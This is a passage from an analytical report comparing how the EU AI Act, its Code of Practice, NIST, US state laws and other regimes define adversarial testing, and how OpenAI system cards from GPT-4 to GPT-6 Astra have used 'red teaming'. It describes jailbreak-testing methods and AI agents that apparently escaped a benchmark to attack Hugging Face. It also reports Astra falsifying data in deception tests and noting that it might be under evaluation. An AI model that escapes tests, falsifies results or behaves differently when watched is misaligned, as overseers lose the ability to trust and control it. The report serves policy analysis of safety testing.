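Under this NIST version, the pharmacy chain's stored questions count as model testing rather than red teaming. So does a fixed set of questions that measures how much a model knows about biological weapons, although the Department of Commerce had asked companies to report that kind of result as red teaming. An AI attacker working without people wouldn't count as red teaming either, because the testers must be human.

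This definition is much more usable than the order's because readers can learn from it what was tested and roughly how. But it describes the levels of testing in one document and doesn't bind other agencies, or even the rest of NIST. The pharmacy's stored questions count as red teaming under only one of the two glossaries, and a company could cite either one as NIST's definition.

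## How other laws and codes define adversarial testing

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to do adversarial testing. Unlike the US executive order, the Act is still in force. But it doesn't define adversarial testing, so developers have to work out what it requires from the surrounding text, a code of practice that many of them have signed, and how the European Commission enforces the Act.

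The duty applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Its risk is systemic, roughly, if its advanced capabilities could cause harm on a scale that affects the whole EU market. According to *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the law firm CMS, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This is a tenth of the general threshold in the US order.

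In the pharmacy example, the duty would normally fall on the developer of the underlying model. CMS suggests that a company building its own chatbot on such a model might also have to comply, but that reading is doubtful because the duty refers to providers of models, not products.

### What the AI Act requires

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Annex XI, which lists the documentation developers must keep, uses the phrase "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", as CMS quotes it.

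Red teaming is therefore one kind of adversarial testing, which is itself one kind of model evaluation. On this reading, red teaming always involves an attempt to make the model fail. That excludes ordinary use, such as parents trying the pharmacy's chatbot at home, which the US order's definition might have included.

The Act also doesn't strictly require red teaming, because it lists red teaming only as an example ("e.g.") of adversarial testing. It allows other kinds but doesn't name them. A developer can't meet the whole duty by measuring capabilities alone, because capability elicitation isn't an attempt to make the model fail.

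The Act is clearer about the purpose of the testing than about its form. An exercise that only provokes rude answers would be adversarial but would have little to do with systemic risk. Finding that a model recommended one wrong dose for a child would probably have little to do with it either, unless the model gives such advice so widely that it threatens public health. CMS describes red teaming more broadly, as a search for prompts that produce "malicious output", and includes plagiarism and breaches of data protection law. A company might have good legal reasons to look for these, but Article 55 may not require it.

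Whether a benchmark run would satisfy Article 55 depends on the benchmark. A virology exam wouldn't, because its questions aren't attacks on the model. A stored list of jailbreaks is harder to exclude, since the Act doesn't require testers to adapt to the model's replies, and the phrase "standardised protocols" suggests fixed procedures. The best argument against the list is that the Act calls for evaluation that reflects the "state of the art". Nasr and colleagues found that attacks that adapt to a defence usually beat it, so a list of last year's jailbreaks is well behind what researchers know how to do. But a developer could reply that "state of the art" describes the protocols and tools for evaluation as a whole, not each part of it.

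The Act apparently lets a developer's own staff do the testing. Its explanatory paragraph on these duties, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 114*, provides for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help to interpret a law but don't impose duties themselves.

Security red teaming belongs under a separate item of Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A team that tries to copy the weights from a server would be testing compliance with that item. Calling this adversarial testing "of the model" would be odd, since the team might never send the model a prompt.

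The duty to document tests also gives developers an incentive not to classify an exercise as adversarial testing. CMS warns that if a company's red team finds harmful output that customers could foreseeably trigger, a court may be more likely to treat the product as defective under EU product liability law. People suing the company may also demand the red team's records, and CMS cannot guarantee that legal privilege would protect those records. The Act limits a developer's freedom to avoid these risks by keeping no records. But because the Act doesn't define adversarial testing, the developer has some room to argue that an embarrassing exercise didn't qualify.

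### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act lets developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary tool written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. A developer that doesn't sign must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

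CSET called the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives examples of evaluation methods that include "benchmarks, red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing, human uplift studies". It also mentions simulations and *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Under this wording, red teaming is a kind of adversarial testing, while benchmarks and uplift studies are separate methods.

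These are only examples, so a signatory doesn't have to use all of them. The same measure does require "open-ended testing of the model" to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This measure of the Code therefore explicitly requires an open-ended search but not an adversary, which is the reverse of what the Act explicitly requires.

Signatories have to include some attacks in their testing. Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to assess how well safeguards work, including "under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Fine-tuning here means training the model further so that it stops refusing. The more a developer relies on its safeguards to judge the risk acceptable, the more thorough this testing must be. A developer with a weak model could therefore do less than one that depends on safeguards to contain a dangerous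 model.

This is sensible, but it lets a signatory with a weak model do very little adversarial testing and still follow the Code. Article 55 has no such exception. The Code's drafters acknowledge that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The Code defines capability elicitation, which it treats as a separate subject, but does not define red teaming. Developers must use elicitation methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, including when the model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model and test it with the tools and scaffolding they expect it to have in use. For example, a developer that gives the model one attempt at a task does not meet this standard if a criminal would give it fifty.

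The developer then has to compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when it is "fully elicited", and report the comparison to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This should let the office tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or from strong safeguards.

Several other rules make it hard to pass off a quick exercise as a full evaluation:

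- The evaluation team needs expertise in the risk it is testing, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field.
- It needs adequate access, including to a helpful-only version where appropriate.
- The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.
- The developer must report how it scored each relevant evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs.

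The last rule comes close to what Chaudhry asked the US government to demand, since a regulator who can read the samples has less need to trust the label. However, if one answer in 100 contains a workable plan for a weapon, five random samples will miss it about 95 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must also supply any record that significantly affects the understanding of a risk.

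The public gets much less detail than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive information. They can therefore satisfy the regulator with a detailed account of their testing while telling the public only that they did "extensive red teaming".

### Two meanings in one document

The Code's glossary defines ordinary words such as "appropriate" and "including" but not red teaming or adversarial testing. The omission matters little in the part about model evaluation. But an appendix on protecting models from theft uses red teaming in its older, security sense, requiring "frequent red-teaming", as appropriate to the risk, to check network and physical access and find security gaps.

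A signatory could thus red team its offices under one part of the Code and its model under another. The context in the Code makes clear which is meant, but a developer's statement that it carried out the red teaming the Code requires would not. The same appendix lists bug bounties separately, although they would probably have counted as red teaming under the US order.

Benchmarks also help determine whether a model needs external evaluation. Signatories may skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To show this, a signatory runs lightweight benchmarks and confirms that the new model scores no higher than the old one, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The signatory must also have no reason to expect materially greater risk from the new model.

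The benchmark run is therefore not enough by itself, but it can help a developer avoid a much more demanding test. The comparison model could have been released before the Code existed, so it may never have gone through the Code's own process. The developer must only know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exemption is reasonable for a slightly smaller version of a well-understood model, but riskier if safeguards differ in ways that the benchmarks don't measure.

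### Who has to do the testing

The Code is stricter than the Act about outside testers. Unless a model qualifies for the exemption, signatories must have it tested by independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. They may skip external testing only if they searched early and found no one qualified, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code defines independent evaluators as those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

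After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again subject to the exemption. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. They normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days, and they may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. These terms give testers selected by the developer much of the protection that American researchers asked the Copyright Office for and didn't get, but they give other testers less.

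Whether the Act itself requires outside evaluators is less certain. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes their involvement as a key element of assessing risk, "as set out in Article 55(1)(b)". But that provision only requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and doesn't mention external evaluators. This matters little for companies that signed the Code, but one that didn't could argue that its own staff are enough, particularly since the recital allows for internal testing.

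### How the Commission has applied the duties

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until August 2027 to make models released before the rules took effect comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and impose fines.

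The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. It reports that one set covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release, while another went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

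The Commission is also preparing to run some tests itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for examining the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. If the Commission runs its own tests, it will depend less on how developers define adversarial testing.

By October, the main legal dispute was about when the Act applies, rather than what adversarial testing means. It arose from that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. The models acted as attackers, and the test did not necessarily involve anyone attacking them. Under the Act, this looks more like a capability evaluation than adversarial testing, even though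 it ended in a real attack on Hugging Face.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Their argument has a basis in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's response that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

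The recital calls for adversarial testing "in particular" before a model's first release, but on the lawyers' reading the law doesn't cover a model until its release. One way to reconcile the two is to read the law as requiring developers to have completed the testing by the time they put the model on the market. The Commission could then punish a developer for releasing an untested model, but would have a harder time regulating how safely the developer conducted the tests.

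On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but sometimes learned about incidents from the press. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices. All the companies had answered the August requests, and the Commission was still analysing their replies.

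ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, at the same briefing, Virkkunen called the use of external experts to test very capable models an obligation under the AI Act. That goes further than the wording of Article 55, but it indicates how the Commission intends to read the article. She also described formal investigations as a possible later step. Some news reports had already called the October inquiry an investigation, but requests for information do not establish a breach.

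The AI Office has been working out who qualifies as an external evaluator. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces another workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations like those Anthropic and OpenAI have begun. The workshop will cover, among other questions, who should grade the evaluators and when a developer may redact their reports.

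The Commission has therefore been clearer in its public statements about who should do the testing than about what the testing should involve. Who does it may be the more urgent question, since a well-qualified outsider with a month and a helpful-only model is unlikely to just run a stored list of prompts. But for a developer that hasn't signed the Code, the duty in Article 55 is about as vague as before.

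### US states, China, South Korea and the G7

Colorado's legislature dealt with the lack of a definition by borrowing NIST's. Its 2024 AI Act was mainly about discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans. It offered a defence to companies that found and cured a violation through adversarial testing or red teaming, as NIST defines or uses those terms, if they also followed a recognised framework for managing risk. The legislature has since amended the Act, so the 2024 wording shows how lawmakers have drafted such a provision but may not reflect current Colorado law.

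The Colorado text's reference to NIST would have done little to settle what counts as red teaming, because NIST's own glossaries differ on whether running stored questions qualifies. The text covered terms that NIST "uses" as well as those it defines, so a company's lawyers would have had even more documents to choose from.

A Texas law passed in 2025 protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing. The law mentions adversarial and red team testing only as examples, so whether a test counts as red teaming hardly matters. A company that found the violation by running a benchmark would also be protected.

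California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use third parties in doing so. The statute leaves the choice of tests largely to the developers. A developer that promises expert attacks in its published framework but runs only a benchmark would be at fault mainly for not following that framework.

China's requirements for generative AI services are much more specific. A 2024 technical document for security assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversive content to discrimination. Assessors who check answers by hand draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Separate banks contain questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer.

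The second of these banks is a useful addition, because a model that refuses everything would fail it. But providers can meet the numerical requirements without anyone improvising an attack. The pharmacy chain's test of two thousand stored questions would be the right kind of exercise, though it would need different questions. The rule defines a benchmark precisely, but it doesn't establish how the model would respond to a person who reads its refusal and tries again.

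South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires those responsible for AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act's main safety duty is to manage risk and doesn't specify a particular test, so it doesn't settle whether anyone has to attack the system.

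The G7's voluntary code for AI developers, agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima process, names red teaming as one example of an evaluation method. It recommends a combination of methods, with both internal and independent external testing, but does not define red teaming or set a minimum amount of it. Two different benchmarks might count as a "combination", though one alone would not.

### Whether the law should leave the term open

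The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Is the term defined? | What is the test for? | Who must do it? | Would a benchmark run be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | Finding and reducing systemic risks | Developers of the most powerful models, apparently with their own staff if they wish | Not with ordinary questions; arguable with stored attacks |
| EU Code, model evaluation | No, but it has detailed rules on method | The same, including whether safeguards withstand attack | Signatories and, usually, independent outsiders | No, though it can support an exemption from outside testing |
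| EU Code, security | No | Checking access to networks and buildings | Signatories, as appropriate to the risk | No |
| Colorado, 2024 wording | By reference to NIST | Finding violations that a company can cure | Nobody; it supports a defence | Depends on which NIST document applies |
| Texas, 2025 | No | Finding violations | Nobody; it supports a defence | Yes, if it finds the violation |
| California, SB 53 | No | Assessing catastrophic risks | Large developers, by methods they publish | Depends largely on the developer's framework |
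| China, 2024 requirements | No; they specify question banks instead | Finding prohibited or harmful content | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Largely yes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No | Managing risks throughout a system's life | Those responsible for the largest systems | The main duty doesn't rule it out |
| G7 Hiroshima code | No | Identifying and reducing risks | Organisations that choose to follow it | Not a single one |

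The argument for leaving the term open is that testing changes faster than legislation. A phrase like "state of the art" can become more demanding without an amendment. A statute that defined the term as writing prompts, as was common in 2023, would have covered agents badly, and a developer could have complied with it while ignoring what its model did with a web browser. Samwald and colleagues similarly want the Code interpreted in light of its purpose because AI develops so quickly, and they would recognise new methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

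CSET's 2023 warning about undefined testing requirements is the argument against this approach, since a developer under commercial pressure has good reason to prefer the cheapest interpretation. Requiring the "state of the art" gives some protection, but a regulator has to prove what the state of the art was and that the developer fell short of it, and the developer will usually know more about both.

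The vagueness does fairly little harm under the Colorado and Texas wording, because a company gets a defence only if its test discovers the violation. It could do more harm under a duty like Article 55, where a developer benefits from having done the test whatever the result, so a weak test that finds nothing may be the most convenient kind.

The Code reduces this danger without defining red teaming. It specifies the testers' skills, time and access, and gives the regulator some of the raw results. That seems a better use of legal detail than China's question counts, which are easy to verify but don't require testers to respond to the model's output. But the Code is voluntary. For developers who haven't signed it, the EU could close the largest gap in Article 55 by requiring testers to adapt their attacks to the model, while leaving the choice of methods to them.

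## How system cards have used the term since GPT-4

A customer who wants to know how a developer tested its model has to rely on the system card because, unlike the EU's AI Office, she can't demand the raw results. What she learns from the card depends on what the developer meant by "red teaming" that year.

OpenAI wrote all the system cards for its models from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, so changes in their wording most likely reflect changes in the company's practice or vocabulary. Between March 2023 and September 2026, OpenAI moved most of its capability tests out of red teaming and came to use the term mainly for attacks on safeguards. The change is incomplete, and the term still has at least five uses in the newest card.

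### GPT-4 and the other meanings of 2023

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to "qualitatively probe, adversarially test, and generally provide feedback on the GPT-4 models", according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. Giving general feedback doesn't require attacking the models. OpenAI divided the work into stress testing, boundary testing and red teaming, but referred to all three "informally as 'red teaming'".

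In a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI uses red teaming in the strict sense for "probing our organization's capabilities and resilience to attacks", which is close to the security meaning. It distinguishes this from stress testing and boundary testing, which look for edge cases and other ways the model might cause harm. By that standard, an education specialist who spent a week talking to GPT-4 was not red teaming. OpenAI wrote that it was working towards clearer terminology, partly to avoid "false assurances", but kept the familiar term for simplicity and because it had used it with its collaborators. It had therefore already conceded much of the point when CSET reported later that year that some experts saw prompting as closer to stress testing or boundary testing.

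The card also borrows an earlier definition of red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. Executive Order 14110 used almost the same words seven months later. The similarity suggests that the order's loose definition reflected how people in the field already wrote about red teaming. The order's drafters may not have read the card, since both documents could have drawn on the same source.

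OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to examine GPT-4, in subjects from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and healthcare. The Frontier Model Forum's case study gives 41, and the two figures may count different groups. OpenAI warned that its experts mostly had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the way it found them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already considering.

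Some of the experts tested an early version of GPT-4 with minimal safeguards, and others tested later versions whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI had found that the base model, which it had not yet trained to follow instructions, was too hard for them to use effectively. Its own staff did adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March 2023, days before the release. So although more than 50 experts helped test GPT-4, most of what they learned was about versions that the public never used. OpenAI often chose to describe the early version because it showed the risks more clearly.

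Even in 2023, OpenAI called only some of its tests red teaming. It described the Alignment Research Center's test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources as a "preliminary model evaluation". It also built what it called quantitative evaluations, which gave the model prompts about hate speech, self-harm and illicit acts and used classifiers and people to sort the answers. In its card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, OpenAI again listed evaluations separately from the findings of expert red teamers, and put what it had learned from early users in a third category. In these cards, OpenAI mainly separated experts' open-ended judgements from numerical scores. Red teaming included both experts asking GPT-4 what it knew about pathogens and experts trying to make it insult someone.

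Other developers used the term differently that year. Meta red teamed Llama 2 largely to produce training data, while Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts to measure a model capability.

### GPT-4o and the discovery of capabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has a much more detailed account of who did what. GPT-4o could listen and speak, and more than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tested it from early March to late June 2024. The work had four phases:

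- Ten people held single exchanges with early versions that took in sound and text.
- Thirty people tested versions with early safeguards, which could also take in images, and some of their conversations ran to several turns.
- Sixty-five people tested later versions and release candidates with better safeguards.
- Sixty-five people used the final candidates through the iPhone app, as a customer would.

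According to this list, the safeguards changed between phases, and the last group tested something close to the product. Red teaming of the version for software developers was still under way when OpenAI published the card.

OpenAI's instructions to the red teamers were as broad as those for GPT-4. It asked them to carry out "exploratory capability discovery", assess new risks and stress test the safeguards. These tasks correspond roughly to capability elicitation, open-ended harm discovery and safeguard testing.

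The results were just as varied. Some red teamers got the model to repeat false information aloud and make up conspiracy theories, and worried that a persuasive voice would make these more harmful. Others noticed that it spoke some languages with a foreign accent. Several were scientists who tried to bring out its scientific abilities, and one found that it understood research-level quantum physics, calling this useful for "a more intelligent brainstorming partner". The 2024 card includes this as a red teaming finding, but it is hard to see as a flaw or a vulnerability, which is what red teamers look for under OpenAI's 2023 definition.

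OpenAI also built several quantitative evaluations around the red teamers' findings, reused some of their conversations to test safeguards with a variety of voices, and in some cases generated artificial training examples based on their insights.

OpenAI reported formal capability tests separately in the card, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. In the hacking tests, GPT-4o attempted 172 challenges, with ten tries at each, and solved 19 percent of the high-school-level ones but only 1 percent of the professional ones. For biology, OpenAI ran an uplift study in which experts and novices answered questions with the internet, with GPT-4o or with a version that didn't refuse. METR and Apollo Research did "third party assessments" after OpenAI had released the text version. OpenAI divided the work by programme as much as by question, so a biologist's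 discovery about the model's knowledge could appear as red teaming or as a Preparedness result, depending on who had recruited her.

### How attacks and capability tests became evaluations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls some tests that use attacks "evaluations" rather than red teaming. For its jailbreak evaluation, OpenAI inserted harmful requests from an existing test set into known jailbreaks and had another model judge the answers. The main reasoning model avoided unsafe answers at least 99.5 percent of the time in each of four categories of harm, and the faster everyday model did so between 93.4 and 97.8 percent of the time. OpenAI also uses "evaluations" for its stored tests of prompt injection in web browsing, coding and other tools.

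This is consistent with the view that a fixed set of attacks is a benchmark rather than red teaming. OpenAI had also stopped using "red teaming" for some expert testing of capabilities, such as biologists' probing of GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes further, describing tests of the model's hacking ability as an "expert-led assessment" and an "external evaluation". In the GPT-4 card, experts who explored what a model could do for a hacker were part of the red team. For the expert-led assessment, computer security specialists set Astra to break into a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then realised that this version lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. In the external evaluation,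 the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The card's section "Red-teaming for Jailbreaks" covers attacks on the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI's own testing was mostly automated. It replayed known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of them, and ran automated searches for new ones. Much of this work used the model's *chain of thought* (the text it writes while reasoning towards an answer) and OpenAI's internal rules for what the safeguards should block. Customers can see neither, so the attackers had a considerable advantage.

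The old jailbreaks and their variations did not produce a successful attack on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. But the searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write such attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI doesn't state how many it found. It estimates that one measured part of the work took 200,000 hours of computing on a standard type of chip, excluding the computing used by the attacking models.

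Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards, using human testers and software. Unlike ordinary customers, they were told which layer had blocked an attempt. OpenAI reports that the organisations found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria.

The section heading therefore reflects the main meaning of red teaming in 2026 fairly well, but it doesn't reliably indicate the method. OpenAI counts replaying known jailbreaks as red teaming, even though this method doesn't adapt to the target. Elsewhere in the card, automated attackers talk to Astra over several turns and change their strategy based on its answers, and OpenAI calls that an evaluation. If adaptation separates red teaming from a benchmark, these two labels are reversed.

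The same attacking software can also appear under several labels. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training Astra to resist them. GPT-Red also helped write the stored jailbreaks in one of the evaluations, and OpenAI gives it as an example of better red teaming methods. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI mentions finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 through "intensive automated red-teaming" when it describes an improvement to safeguards. Red teaming still supplies material for defences, as it did for Llama 2.

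### The cards side by side

The table compares exercises rather than system cards, because one card may describe several. It includes two exercises that OpenAI calls evaluations, because they are attacks that another company might well call red teaming.

| Exercise | What the developer calls it | Who did it | What they tested | Method | Size or length | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
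| Llama 2 (2023) | Red teaming | More than 350 people, including specialists | Successive versions during training | People wrote attacks, and Meta trained on them | Several months | On average, each new version refused 90% of prompts that had worked before |
| GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI | "Red teaming", used informally | More than 50 outside experts | Early versions, some with unfinished safeguards | Open-ended conversation in several rounds | From August 2022 | Descriptions of risks, with chosen examples |
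| GPT-4o (2024), OpenAI | External red teaming | More than 100 outsiders | Versions from early development to final candidates | Conversation, increasingly by voice and with images | Early March to late June 2024 | Descriptions of weaknesses and abilities, and material for new tests |
| GPT-5 (2025), known jailbreaks, OpenAI | Evaluation | OpenAI | The reasoning model and the everyday model | Stored jailbreaks with harmful requests inserted | A fixed set | 93.4% to 99.9% of answers not unsafe, depending on model and harm |
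| GPT-6 Astra (2026), long conversations, OpenAI | Evaluation | Automated attackers | The model without its production safeguards | Attacks that adapt to its answers | Varies with the number of attempts allowed | More robust than earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra, internal attacks, OpenAI | Automated red teaming | OpenAI | The model with its safeguards | Known jailbreaks, variations and searches for new ones | About 200,000 chip-hours for one part | New jailbreaks found and addressed; number not stated |
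| GPT-6 Astra, outside attacks, OpenAI | Third-party red teaming | Four unnamed organisations; number of people not stated | The model with its safeguards | People and software, with feedback on what was blocked | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra, deception tests, OpenAI | Tests in "red-team environments" | Apollo Research | A near-final version; safeguards not stated | Invented situations in which the model might deceive or sabotage | Three days | False labels in 0.17% of runs of one task |

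The most obvious change in OpenAI's rows is in who does the red teaming. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI counted people, their languages and their fields, but by 2026 it counted computing time and organisations. The GPT-4o card is much shorter than Astra's, yet it gives the number of people who took part in each phase and roughly when. Astra's card gives neither the number of testers at the four organisations that attacked the model nor the hours they spent.

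The results in the early cards are mostly stories about what an expert found, which are easy to understand but hard to compare. In Astra's card, a finding counts only if it meets a definition. That is an improvement if the definition is good, but readers also have to know the definition to understand the result.

The series supports the claim that capability tests moved out of red teaming, with exceptions. OpenAI based its conclusion that Astra could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats partly on four laboratory question sets, "in addition to red-teaming, external testing and previous wet-lab uplift studies". Red teaming here is evidence about what the model can do, as it was in 2023, so the term does not always refer to safeguards in recent cards.

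Other developers may not have followed the same path. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers coded elicitation rather than red teaming, so it can't establish how often developers use "red teaming" for each kind of work. Its gaps do suggest that a similar table for the whole industry would contain many blanks. Hoda Heidari's group studied red teaming, but its six exercises are too few to establish a trend.

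### Sentences that are easy to misread

Astra's system card reports that OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks. A few paragraphs later, the sentence about the four outside organisations begins "No jailbreaks that met these criteria", and someone reading quickly could take it to mean that nobody managed to jailbreak Astra.

To meet the criteria, a jailbreak first had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid. The assessors then checked how much of its ability the model retained, much as Clymer and colleagues recommend. For cyberattacks, they used ExploitBench, starting with a small part of it. This is a sensible way to find the jailbreaks that would help a serious criminal, but the card doesn't include the thresholds. A jailbreak that extracted forbidden material with a moderate loss of quality could have fallen below them.

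It is still useful to know that four experienced groups, with more information than a real attacker would have, did not find a severe jailbreak in the time they had. But without the number of hours, readers can't tell how much effort an attack requires.

A second phrase appears in the GPT-5.5 system card, released earlier in 2026, where OpenAI writes that its tests included "targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities". This could refer to capability elicitation or to safeguard testing, so a reader can't tell what a good result would mean. By itself, the sentence supports only the claim that someone did adversarial work focused on those two subjects. It also mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but they were trying the model on real uses and should not be counted as red teamers.

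In Astra's card, a test that OpenAI calls "Cyber red-teaming" measures how often the model itself completes the work of a security red team for a customer who is allowed to ask for it. Astra scored 7.4 percent under its ordinary safeguards and 76.9 percent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security professionals. These figures could be mistaken for the rate at which red teamers broke through Astra's defences, but a higher score is better here because the programme exists to help defenders.

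Apollo Research used "red-team environments" to test whether Astra would falsify data, rather than whether it could be made to reveal forbidden information. The environments included a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41 percent of Apollo's samples at one setting, Astra remarked that it might be under evaluation. Apollo had three days for the work and doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

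Numbers about the same subject can mislead even when none of the words is ambiguous. Astra's card has at least three results on dangerous biology:

- On stored prompts in the most severe category, drawn from red teaming, real use and artificial examples, the model's answers scored 99.8 percent for safety.
- On stored jailbreaks about severe biological harm, the model refused 98.2 percent of the time without its production safeguards.
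- On requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, a version with safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the time.

The model with safeguards seems to have done worse than the model without them, probably because the requests differed and SecureBio drew the line between acceptable and dangerous questions in a different place. SecureBio has also noted that answers other than refusals vary a good deal in risk. OpenAI reports the third result in its red teaming section, although it calls SecureBio's test an external evaluation and the test measures how a model handles both harmful and harmless requests. Someone could cite the first figure to promote a model or the third to criticize one, and truthfully connect either with red teaming.

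The second result also doesn't support a fair comparison between models. On a related set of jailbreaks, about high-risk rather than severe biological harm, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent and Astra 97.3 percent. OpenAI explains that the attacking software was set up to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which reduces the chance that Astra had simply learned the attacks. But the comparison is still unfair to the older models, because that attacker also targeted them.

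### Which model the card is about

A statement that "GPT-6 was red teamed" would also leave unclear which model was tested, because GPT-6 is a family. On 22 September 2026, almost three weeks after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI added an appendix about two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both have the safeguards that OpenAI built for the GPT-5.6 generation. The four organisations that failed to find a severe jailbreak were testing Astra with its own safeguards, so their result doesn't carry over to Sol or Luna. Luna refused 73 percent of the stored jailbreaks about severe biological harm, compared with 98.2 percent for Astra.

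Developers sometimes rely on one model's safety results for another. OpenAI treated its results for the GPT-5 reasoning model as strong evidence about a more powerful setting of the same model, and didn't repeat those evaluations. It generally did the same for GPT-5.5 Pro, but tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This is reasonable when the underlying model is identical, but customers who pay for the more powerful setting may be using a configuration that nobody attacked in testing.

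System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026. It corrected some health scores, renamed one measure of the model's behaviour, removed a chart that had caused confusion, and added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable. So two people who quote the Astra card may be quoting different versions.

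### Why developers leave things out

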